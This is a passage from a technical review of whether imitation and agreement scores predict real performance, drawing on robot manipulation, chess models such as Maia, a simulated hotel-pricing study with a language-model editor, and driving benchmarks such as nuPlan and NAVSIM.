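| New tasks | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Many policies almost never succeeded with new backgrounds or new tasks, so their success rates gave little basis for ranking them. Huang and colleagues advise caution with both scores in these two cases.

The real-arm tests compared four policies at a time on four tasks, once with new objects and once with new surroundings, making eight comparisons. Using the critical-interval error instead of the plain error improved the rank correlation in five, left it unchanged in two and worsened it in one. It led to a better choice of policy in only two. In one of these, pouring water in new surroundings, the policy chosen by plain error was 223 Elo points below the best. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons,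 and a gap of that size means the better policy should win about 78% of comparisons between the two, counting ties as half.

Both scores failed, with a rank correlation of +0.40, when the robot had to unplug a charger in new surroundings. For this task and towel folding, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations, so a policy could have a high error simply because it moved like the people it learned from.

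Huang and colleagues list this dependence on a consistent style of demonstration as a limitation. Their score also doesn't account for how the robot's actions change its surroundings, so it can misjudge a policy that solves the task in a valid way that the demonstrations don't include. They consider it less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory. The score also wouldn't detect an arm that never starts, because the marked intervals usually begin when the gripper is already near an object.

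### When the reference policy can be improved on

Any squared error, weighted or not, treats every difference from the reference as a loss. To see when this is justified, suppose the candidate changes the reference's action by a small amount δ in one state and the reference then takes over. If the return varies smoothly with the action, the advantage is approximately

$$A(s,\,a_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\approx g\,\delta-\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2$$

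Here *g* is the rate at which the return rises as the action moves away from the reference's, and *c* is how quickly that rate falls. If the reference's action is the best, *g* is zero and only the squared term is left, so a squared error weighted by *c*/2 measures the loss correctly.

If the reference's action isn't the best, the direction of a change from it matters. With *g* = 2 and *c* = 1, a change of +1 gains 1.5 points and a change of −1 loses 2.5, although both have a squared error of 1. The best change, +2, gains 2 points, but the score would rank it last of the three because its squared error is 4.

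A policy that agrees perfectly with its reference also can't earn a higher return than the reference, whether that is a pricing rule, a clinician or a master of the board game Go. To exceed that level, the developers of the Go program AlphaGo first trained a network to predict expert moves, then had it play against itself to learn to win rather than to predict more accurately (Silver, 2016).

AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that a commentator took it for a mistake, according to the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance*. The move would also have counted as an error in a match rate with human experts. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and overtook it within 36 hours. Its developers wrote that its strategy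 may be "qualitatively different to human play", as quoted in Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

### Several good actions

An agreement score can also penalise a policy for a choice that makes no difference to performance. Suppose an obstacle stands in a robot's path, and the expert passes it on the left (action −1) in half of the demonstrations and on the right (action +1) in the other half. A policy that always passes on the left has a squared error of 0 in half of the demonstrations and 4 in the other half, an average of 2. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle (action 0) has a squared error of 1 in every demonstration, so it scores better.

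This kind of averaging doesn't raise a match rate, but a perfect copy of the expert can still score lower than a different policy. If an expert chooses one of two equally good actions 70% of the time and the other 30%, a policy that makes the same random choice matches the recording 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A policy that always takes the more common action matches it 70% of the time, although both policies have the same return as the expert.

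Log loss ranks these two policies in the opposite order. It is lowest for the exact copy and infinite for a policy that gives the less common action zero probability. No policy can have an expected match rate above 70% here, so a policy can match well below 100% of the time without losing any points.

### Move-matching in chess

Chess is a good place to measure this because some programs play far better than any human and millions of recorded games show how humans play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players in one 100-point rating band on the website Lichess. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525.

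They compared Maia with Stockfish and Leela, two programs designed to win, on 10,000 games from each band. They left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table gives each program's highest match rate in any band.

| Program | Highest match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% |
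| Leela, early version | 26.3% |
| Leela, late version | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, looking 1 move ahead | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 41.1% |

(For Stockfish, a move by either side counts as one.)

In all nine rating bands, every Maia network matched more human moves than every version of Leela and Stockfish. Ranking by agreement would therefore put networks that imitate amateurs above programs that would beat them almost every time. The networks also play worse than the people they imitate, at least at the top of the range. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the strongest Maia network hundreds of Elo points below players rated 1900 to 1999.

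The reversal occurs between different kinds of program. As Leela improved from random play to superhuman strength, its match rate mostly rose too. But among programs that already play well, the match rate has little to do with strength. Stockfish matches almost the same share of human moves whether it looks 11, 13 or 15 moves ahead, although these versions differ considerably in strength. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later tested three versions of Leela, whose average match rates were between 43.6% and 44.5%, and the strongest version had the second-highest rate.

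Some of the disagreements probably did no harm. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia and Leela both matched human moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best. When several moves were about equally good, a program could more easily differ from the human without playing a worse move.

Newer models match more human moves. On a common test set, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) and 57.1% for its own Maia-3. The same type of network, trained on games Leela had played against itself, made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and Leela then won several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. The same design can therefore produce a human-like player or a stronger engine, depending on the games used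 to train it.

In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026), Dziwniel and Lu reported a model that takes the players' remaining time into account and scored 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3. They also compared two smaller networks, one with access to the clock and one without. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the network with the clock matched 59.1% of their moves and the other 56.6%.

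The network with the clock matched human moves more often than the one without it but played worse, because imitating humans well includes imitating their blunders. Rushed human moves lose an average of 136 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) compared with Stockfish's best move, up from 60 when players have plenty of time. The network without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than the humans did, while the one with the clock lost 1.4 more.

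### When agreement and strength rise together

Improving play can also increase agreement with human moves. Jacob and colleagues added a short search to Maia that favours moves with good results but penalises departures from the network's predictions. With a moderate penalty, the match rate for players rated 1900 to 1999 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the weakest penalty they tried, it fell to 52.4%. With some settings, the version with search matched more human moves than the network alone and won more than 90% of games against it.

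They suggest that strong players plan ahead, which the network can't do well without search. Their results fit a pattern in which improving a candidate tends to make it more similar to the reference while it is weaker than the reference, and less similar once it is stronger.

With a stronger reference, both can rise further. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations of the most likely moves. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1%. Among players rated above 2800, the improvement grew with rating. The top group had only 105 players, but 91% of them became easier to predict.

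A policy that learns only from imitation can also exceed the cap if its reference combines many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one network on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500 when they almost always chose the move they considered most likely. Weak players often find a good move, but their blunders differ, so the good move can still be the most common one. Choosing the most common move works like a majority vote and also gives the highest expected match rate, so in this case the policy with the highest expected agreement score plays better than the people it learned from.

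A network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than they did, perhaps because their moves were less varied. Zhang and colleagues used a measure based on the performance difference identity to see where the improvement came from. Choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, compared with choosing each move as often as the players did. Most of this gain came from a small share of positions, some with gains of more than 5 points.

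### Predictability as a separate goal

Someone may want a policy to agree with the reference even if this lowers the return. Dziwniel and Lu mention practice opponents, coaching tools that show the moves a learner would make, and systems that detect cheating. A network that plays too well is worse for all of these uses.

An operator may have a similar reason outside games. Suppose a company has approved a rule after a legal and safety review. A policy that departs from the rule may earn more, but each departure is a decision that nobody has reviewed. If the system follows the rule, staff who know the rule can also predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. In a related argument about collaboration, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that algorithms often approach problems differently from people, which can make them hard to learn from or even dangerous to follow.

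In other cases, following convention raises the return itself. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow human drivers' customs rather than a solution it found by training with copies of itself. That solution may work perfectly in a simulator full of those copies but cause a crash on the road. A simulator with realistic drivers would reveal the problem, so the example is partly an argument for a better closed-loop test.

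The measured return can also leave out things the operator cares about. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) scored two-armed robot policies on success and on other qualities such as smoothness and collisions. The policy with the highest success rate was best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other qualities. When packing a box, one policy succeeded in 54% of trials and another in 48%, but the second moved with a quarter of the jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), so an operator might reasonably prefer it. To account for smoothness, though, it's better to measure jerk directly than to measure agreement with an expert who happens to move smoothly.

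If predictability is the goal, agreement is the result to measure rather than a stand-in for the return. The developer should then measure it during the candidate's own runs as well as on recordings. Weighting disagreements by advantage would be wrong here, because a departure can surprise the people who rely on the rule even if it leaves the return unchanged or improves it.

An operator who wants both can decide how much return to give up for predictability. Jacob and colleagues do this by maximising

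$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}})$$

where *u* is the expected reward, *D* measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a policy that imitates humans, and λ sets the price of a departure. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, the resulting policy predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

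## Matching the overall action mix but not each episode

Most of the evidence so far concerns scores that compare two policies' actions in the same situation. An auditor can calculate a histogram distance from only two lists of past actions, but that distance doesn't show whether a policy took each action at the right time.

### Pooled, episode and reference-state distance

The histogram distance D1 ranges from 0 (identical action mixes) to 2 (no actions in common). Half of D1 is the smallest share of the candidate's decisions that would have to change to make the mixes equal. For example, at a distance of 0.2, the candidate would have to change at least 10% of its decisions.

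For the pooled and episode versions that Zhu and Chang use, let *p*<sub>*e*</sub>(*a*) be the share of decisions in episode *e* on which the candidate takes action *a*, and *q*<sub>*e*</sub>(*a*) the reference's share when it runs the same episode itself. For *N* episodes of equal length, the two distances are

$$D_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_a\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\big(p_e(a)-q_e(a)\big)\right|$$

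$$D_{\text{episode}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\sum_a\left|p_e(a)-q_e(a)\right|$$

The pooled distance averages over episodes before it takes absolute values, so too many high prices in one episode can cancel too few in another. The episode distance takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation, so it is never smaller than the pooled distance.

The reference-state distance takes each region of the states that the reference visits, such as "early, many rooms left, weak demand", and compares the reference's actions with those the candidate would take there:

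$$D_{\text{ref}}=\sum_r w_r\sum_a\left|p_r(a)-q_r(a)\right|$$

Here *w*<sub>*r*</sub> is the share of the reference's decisions that fall in region *r*.

### A hotel with ten rooms

A hotel has ten rooms. On a quiet night, all ten sell at a price of 80, but only two sell at 160. On a busy night, all ten sell at either price. The reference policy charges 80 on quiet nights and 160 on busy ones. If each night is an episode and half of the nights are busy, the four possible policies compare as follows:

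| Quiet night | Busy night | Revenue from one night of each | Pooled distance | Episode distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 (reference) | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 160 | 1,920 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 80 | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 80 | 1,120 | 0 | 2 |

The last policy swaps the reference's prices between the two nights. It charges each price as often as the reference does, so its pooled distance is 0. Yet it earns less than half as much as the reference, and less than either single-price policy. It sells 12 rooms at an average of 93, while the reference sells 20 at an average of 120. The episode distance ranks this policy worst because its prices are wrong on every night.

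The episode distance fails in the same way when a policy charges the right prices in the wrong order within a night. Suppose five guests who will pay up to 80 try to book early, and five who will pay up to 160 try to book late. The reference charges 80 early and 160 late, and earns 400 + 800 = 1,200. A policy that charges 160 early and 80 late sells nothing at first, then sells five rooms at 80 and earns 400. Both policies use each price half of the time, so the pooled and episode distances are 0.

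The reference-state distance is 2 here if early and late bookings belong to different regions, but 0 again if one region covers both. The distance also leaves out states that only the candidate reaches. By the late stage, the reference always has five rooms left, whereas the policy that started at 160 has ten, a situation that never appears in the reference's records.

Random variation can also make the episode distance positive, even when the candidate's long-run mix exactly matches the reference's. Suppose the reference charges 120 on exactly 15 of the 30 days in every episode and 140 on the other 15, while the candidate flips a coin each day to choose between the two prices. Over many episodes, the pooled distance approaches 0, but the episode distance averages about 0.14.

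A more complete comparison would count how often each policy takes each action in each state during its own runs. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines imitation as closeness between these joint distributions of states and actions. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the two policies' average rewards per step can differ by at most half the D1 distance between their joint distributions. A histogram of actions alone gives no such limit, because the reward for an action usually depends on the state.

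A pooled comparison can still rule out a close match, because a candidate that acts exactly as the reference does in every state must also have the same overall mix over those states. *CoDrift* (Ni, Mei and Xu, 2026) proves this for a fixed set of states. Its training data contain only one recorded action for almost every state, so a state-by-state target is noisy. Adding a pooled target to the state-by-state one raised average success on four simulated control tasks from 78.5% to 85.3%.

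### The hotel-pricing study

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, July 2026) compared all three distances with revenue in a simulated hotel. In the simulator, two hotels each have 100 rooms to sell over a 30-day episode. Each day, each hotel posts one of seven prices, from 100 to 220 dollars in steps of 20. About seven potential guests arrive per day in an average market, and more when demand is strong. Each guest books one of the hotels or walks away, and a lower price makes a booking more likely.

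In the July study, Zhu and Chang used a fixed two-part rule as the reference policy. One part calculates the price with the highest expected immediate revenue. The other sets a minimum price, which rises when rooms sell faster than planned.

A candidate policy is a table of 9,000 target prices, one for each combination of 30 time steps, 30 levels of remaining rooms and 10 market conditions. Every target price starts at 120 dollars. Several automated editors then tried to make the table behave more like the reference.

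The system ran the current table on training episodes and sorted the results into 12 regions, defined by two time periods, two levels of remaining rooms and three market conditions. For each region it reported, it gave the editors the current and reference price histograms, the gap between their averages, and whether prices should go up or down. The editors didn't receive the reference's code, its price in any individual state, any revenue or occupancy figures, or the simulator's settings. They could only set or shift the targets in rectangular blocks of the table, and a checker rejected anything else.

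The main editor was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which proposed one patch at a time. It made 20 attempts in a row from the starting table before starting again, and 125 restarts produced 2,500 candidates. The system chose the candidate with the smallest sum of overall D1 distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a second measure of the difference between the mixes, and did not consider revenue.

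For comparison, a direct projection converted the summaries into a table mechanically, and a tree search tried 500 patches without a language model, always developing the five most promising candidates. Two later tree searches each had a budget of 2,461 candidates, nearly as large as the language model's. One picked regions at random, and the other used the summaries to choose them. Zhu and Chang ran every selected policy on the same 5,000 held-out episodes.

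Revenue per available room is total revenue divided by the hotel's 100 rooms. It equals occupancy (the share of rooms sold) times the average rate (the average price of a sold room). Amounts are in dollars.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Occupancy | Average rate | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Reference-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 108.75 | 77.0% | 141.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
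| Language-model editor | 108.47 | 79.6% | 136.21 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Direct projection | 107.90 | 80.2% | 134.54 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Unedited starting policy | 102.75 | 85.6% | 120.00 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Shuffled feedback, best by revenue | 102.60 | 79.6% | 128.97 | 0.456 | 0.873 | 1.316 |
| Guided search | 99.70 | 75.1% | 132.67 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 75.8% | 130.45 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
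| Shuffled feedback, best by closeness | 94.30 | 72.5% | 130.03 | 0.294 | 0.919 | 1.485 |
| Random search | 93.90 | 73.7% | 127.41 | 0.090 | 0.883 | 0.680 |

The starting policy has the same score on all three distances because it always charges 120. Its distance from any reference histogram is twice the share of days on which the reference charges something else, and the average of that share is the same however the days are grouped. A distance of 1.153 means the reference charges 120 on about 42% of days.

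The language model's policy earned only 0.28 less than the reference, with a 95% interval from 0.69 less to 0.15 more. The direct projection earned only 0.57 less than the language model's policy, so most of the gain in revenue didn't require a language model.

Tree search, guided search and random search all brought the pooled distance below the language model's, but the resulting policies all earned less than the table they started from. Guided search reduced the pooled distance from 1.153 to 0.074, so its overall action mix differed from the reference's on fewer than 4% of decisions, but its revenue fell from 102.75 to 99.70.

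### Lower prices and fewer guests

Tree search charged an average of 10.86 less per sold room than the reference, yet sold about one room fewer per episode. A lower rate would normally sell more rooms, as it does for the starting policy, which charges 120 dollars and has 85.6% occupancy. If tree search had sold as many rooms as the reference at its own average rate, it would have earned 100.39. The lower rate therefore accounts for about 8.4 of the 9.8 it lost, and the unsold rooms for about 1.5.

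In the ten-room example, swapping the prices also lowered the average rate and the number of rooms sold. Tree search seems to have made the same kind of mistake, judging by a second distance. A change from 120 to 140 affects D1 as much as a change from 100 to 220, so Zhu and Chang repeated the comparison with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many dollars prices must move, on average, to turn one mix into the other. The pooled Wasserstein distance between tree search and the reference was 3.66.

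Tree search's average daily posted price can therefore differ from the reference's by at most 3.66, but its average rate per sold room was 10.86 lower. The remaining difference of at least 7.20 must come from tree search selling a larger share of its rooms on its lower-priced days than the reference did.

Measured in dollars, tree search was also closer to the reference than the language model's policy was, both in the pooled comparison (3.66 against 6.05) and on the reference's states (6.04 against 16.69). Within episodes, the language model's policy was closest (10.37), followed by the direct projection (11.23) and tree search (15.18). The disagreement between the distances therefore doesn't depend on D1 treating all price differences equally.

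### Shuffled feedback

Zhu and Chang tested whether the language model used the details of its feedback by moving the summaries between regions. A report that prices were too low in a strong market might then appear under a weak one. The format stayed the same, and the system still used the correct summaries to choose the best candidate.

The chosen policy had a pooled distance of 0.294, close to the 0.266 that the language model reached with correct feedback. But it earned 94.30 rather than 108.47, and its episode distance was 0.919 rather than 0.609. An editor can apparently roughly match the overall mix of prices while using them in the wrong situations.

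The shuffled test used 10 restarts instead of 125. This probably doesn't explain the loss, because with correct feedback the editor reached 105.50 after only five restarts. Zhu and Chang also report the shuffled policy with the highest held-out revenue, 102.60. This figure is optimistic because they picked the best of five batches after seeing the results.

More restarts with correct feedback improved both revenue and episode distance. Revenue rose from 105.50 with five restarts to 106.62 with 25 to 75 and 108.47 with 100 or more. Episode distance fell from 0.647 to 0.618 and then 0.609.

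### Rank correlations across the eight policies

Zhu and Chang don't report rank correlations, so the values below were calculated from the eight policies other than the reference. A correlation of +1 means policies closer to the reference always earned more. The last column is the selection regret.

| Distance | ρ, all eight | ρ, without the starting policy | Closest policy | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
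| Pooled | −0.52 | −0.46 | Guided search | 8.77 |
| Episode | +0.55 | +0.86 | Language-model editor | 0 |
| Reference states | −0.21 | −0.18 | Tree search | 9.56 |

Choosing by pooled or reference-state distance would have led to a policy worse than the unedited one. Episode distance did much better, but it badly misranked the starting policy, which had the greatest episode distance of the eight and still earned more than five of the others.

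These correlations are weak evidence about pricing policies in general. A random ordering of eight policies would reach +0.55 or higher about one time in ten, and leaving out one policy raises that correlation to +0.86. The policies are also closely related. They all come from the same starting table and the same kind of feedback, three come from variants of one search method, and two come from the shuffled test. Zhu and Chang picked one of those two for its revenue, so the set isn't a fair sample of the policies an operator might consider.

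The individual reversals are more reliable than the correlations. Over 5,000 episodes, the 95% interval for the language model's revenue runs from 107.61 to 109.34, far above tree search's 98.91. But this interval covers only the variation between episodes. The main result comes from a single run of the language-model editor, and the model's provider doesn't let users fix the random seed, so another run might produce a different policy.

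### Why closeness on the reference's states failed

The reference-state distance misranked policies by revenue even though, unlike the pooled distance, it compares them in the same kinds of situation. Tree search had the smallest distance, 0.328, but earned almost 10 less than the reference. The language model's policy scored 1.197, slightly worse than the unedited table, but earned nearly as much as the reference.

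One reason is that the regions are large. With 12 regions and 9,000 cells, the average region covers 750 cells and about 15 of the 30 days. A policy can have the right mix of prices in a region and still charge the high ones on the wrong days, as in the ten-room hotel. Comparing single cells would avoid this but needs far more data. The held-out episodes contain 150,000 decisions, which would be about 17 per cell if spread evenly, but they are concentrated in the cells that a policy visits often.

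The distance leaves out states that only the candidate reaches, such as having many rooms left after charging too much early on. By the performance difference identity, the candidate's prices in those states also affect its performance.

The distance also doesn't measure how much revenue each difference loses. The starting policy charges a different price from the reference on more than half of the days in the reference's episodes, but it still earns 94% of the reference's revenue, so many of these differences must lose little revenue or cancel out. The language model's policy may have found a different way of pricing that works about as well. Zhu and Chang suggest that it improved the mix within episodes by moving high and low prices between regions, without learning what the reference would do in the reference's own states.

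Finally, the way the system selected candidates made closeness less informative. It compared hundreds or thousands of tables and kept those with price mixes most similar to the reference policy's. Among so many, some will have a similar mix because their errors cancel, and searching for the smallest distance is likely to find them. The system didn't select on the reference-state distance directly, but its feedback compared price mixes in the same 12 regions, so editors that followed it were working towards a similar target.

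Zhu and Chang's figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed. Testing policies from other sources, such as rules written by hotel managers, would show whether reference-state closeness predicts revenue better when the policies haven't been optimised for a similar measure.

### Other cases of a matching total

*When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, shows that even a finer breakdown can hide a local difference. They trained a pricing policy that no longer received its rival's prices. Its overall distance from the reference was 0.024, but the distance was 0.064 in early states with few rooms left. That is still small, about 3% of decisions, but it occurs where few rooms remain to correct a mistake with.

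In one case in the study, the reference also changed its behaviour. The reference rule ran the rival hotel, and its prices depended on its sales. One training method brought the two hotels' price mixes closer together, but the candidate was selling more rooms at lower rates, and the rival's prices fell as well. The distance between two hotels in the same market can therefore shrink because both hotels have changed their prices. Comparing the candidate with a record of the reference in its usual market would reveal the change.

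A histogram distance can also disagree with a match rate. In *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, two policies predicted a rival's price without knowing how many rooms the rival had left. One always charged the most likely price, and the other drew a price at random from the predicted probabilities. The first matched the rival on 78.1% of decisions and the second on 69.5%. But the first had the larger pooled distance (0.032 against 0.018) because it used the less common prices too rarely. The first policy also earned slightly more than the rival.

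Zhu and Chang found a similar pattern in a simulated advertising auction, where an expert paces its bids according to its remaining budget and the candidates can't observe that budget:

| Policy | Value per step | Distance from the expert's bids |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.482 | 0 |
| Always makes the most likely bid | 0.475 | 0.355 |
| Draws bids from the predicted mix | 0.467 | 0.013 |
| Bids aggressively | 0.374 | 0.986 |

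The distance correctly ranks the aggressive bidder worst. But it ranks the imitator with slightly less value above the other imitator, although a gap of 0.008 matters much less than the reversals in the hotel study.

Language models used to simulate people can also match overall behaviour without matching individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had agents play a repeated game in which players choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. Out of nine models, they chose the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling-off. On a grid of players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the agents in 29.1%. But cooperation rates varied less between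 individual agents than between people, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 17.0 percentage points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

Summaries of a policy's rules can be just as misleading. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart by pushing it left or right, then extracted simple rules from each network's training records. For two of the networks, the two sets of rules recommended the same push in all 77 situations they both covered. But in new states, the networks themselves chose the same push only 51.4% of the time. Guessing each network's more common push would have been right 51.3% of the time.

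### Recommended checks

Zhu and Chang recommend reporting several measures together, since each can miss a failure that another reveals:

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Revenue is good, but the policy prices differently from the approved rule | Distances alongside revenue |
| The overall mix is right, but individual episodes are wrong | Episode distance and revenue |
| The policy resembles the reference on its states but does badly in closed loop | Reference-state distance and revenue |
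| The editor ignores where the errors occur | Shuffled feedback |
| The editor changes something outside the policy | Automatic check of every edit |
| The chosen policy suits only the episodes used to choose it | Held-out episodes |

They also advise tracking the gap between training and held-out results, and testing a repaired policy on recordings or in a simulator before any live trial. In their companion study, they add that evaluators should first write down which behaviors of the reference policy they want to preserve and what the deployed policy can observe, then compare the policies within separate groups of states, such as early bookings with few rooms left.

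Held-out revenue would have been enough to reject tree search on performance. The pooled and episode distances don't save any work here, because both require closed-loop runs of the candidate, which normally record revenue too. They are more useful for checking whether a policy still behaves like the approved rule. The direct projection, for instance, earned nearly as much as the reference, but about a third of its prices in an average episode would have to change to match the reference's mix. An operator could calculate the reference-state distance before running the candidate, because it needs only the reference's records and the candidate's outputs. In this study, though, using that distance to choose a policy would have lost the most revenue.

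A closed-loop check in a simulator also depends on how well the simulator predicts demand. The hotel study used one reference rule and one simulator, which Zhu and Chang haven't calibrated to real bookings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pricing system at China Lodging Group, a chain of about two thousand hotels. The company couldn't build a demand simulator it trusted, so the system learned from real bookings.

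## How well open-loop driving scores predict closed-loop driving

Driving researchers have several simulators and large public recordings of human drivers, so they can test the same planner open loop and closed loop. Most planners output a path for the next few seconds as waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed intervals. The reference policy is the human driver in the recording.

### Displacement error

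The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the planned waypoints and the positions the human reached at the same times. If *p̂*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th of *N* planned waypoints and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human's position, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\hat p_i-p_i\right\|,\qquad \text{FDE}=\left\|\hat p_N-p_N\right\|$$

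A plan's average error relative to the human's path doesn't measure whether a car could follow the plan. Suppose one plan runs parallel to the human's path, 0.5 m to the left, and another switches between 0.5 m left and 0.5 m right every half second. Both have an average error of 0.5 m. A car can easily follow the parallel path, but the zigzag needs sideways accelerations of about 8 m/s², roughly as strong as emergency braking.

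In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found that real planners produce many such paths in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from reconstructions of real streets. For one planner, VaVAM, 44% of waypoints broke a limit on turning, acceleration or jerk, mostly in the middle of the path. Smoothing each plan without moving its endpoint changed VaVAM's average error by only 3 cm but raised its closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. For UniAD, one of the camera-based models above, smoothing increased the average error by 3 cm but raised the score from 27.8 to 37.3.

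In the same simulator, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human's path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in runs it completed (2.0 m). This may be partly because HUGSIM's harder scenarios add aggressive vehicles that weren't there when the human drove, so staying close to the human's path can lead to a crash.

### Early comparisons in CARLA and nuPlan

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to predict the steering angle from a camera image. They measured each network's error on recordings, then let it drive in the CARLA simulator. The error was only weakly related to driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

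Two changes made the offline test more informative. One was to measure the error on images from side cameras, which point 30 degrees to the left and right and so show the road roughly as it looks from a car that has turned off course. The other was to replace the squared error. Some alternatives correlated with driving performance more than 60% better. One formula they tested adds up the steering errors over *T* steps, weighted by the speed *v*, before taking the absolute value:

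$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t}-\hat a_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right|$$

Here *V* is the set of recorded frames. If a car is moving at a steady speed and its network alternates between steering 1° too far left and 1° too far right, the errors nearly cancel and the car only wobbles. If the network always steers 1° too far left, the errors add up and the car leaves the road. The average absolute error is 1° in both cases.

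Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan follows the human driver's positions and headings. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds while the other cars either replay the recording or react to the planner. It earns points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, but usually gets zero if it causes a collision. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

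| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop scores is −0.89 with replayed traffic and −0.77 with reactive traffic. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score even though it can't detect other cars, because its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own motion. IDM is a rule more than twenty years old that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and drove safely, which lowered only its open-loop score.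 PDM-Open planned to use the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

PDM-Hybrid takes the first two seconds of its path from PDM-Closed and uses a learned network to correct the rest. The nuPlan controller uses only those two seconds, so the correction doesn't affect the driving. The correction raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop scores stayed the same.

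The closed-loop results have weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found learned planners ahead in open loop and rule-based planners ahead in closed loop, but it warns that the reactive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM, which may favour IDM. This probably isn't the main reason for the reversal, because IDM scores almost the same with replayed traffic. PDM-Closed chooses among candidate paths using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, which may explain part of its lead.

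### NAVSIM's score

The NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in 2024, still starts from recorded moments but no longer measures the distance to the human's path. It simulates the planner's four-second path while the other road users follow their recorded paths, then calculates

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable-area compliance) can each reduce the whole score to zero if the plan causes a crash or leaves the road. The other terms measure time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

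A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.83. If the same plan clipped a parked car, it would score 0. A plan that makes no progress but meets every other condition scores 7/12, or 0.58, so excessive caution lowers the score much less than a crash does.

Strictly speaking, this is no longer an agreement score, because a safe route that differs from the human's can get full marks and a small deviation that causes a crash gets none. But each plan still starts from a position that the human driver reached.

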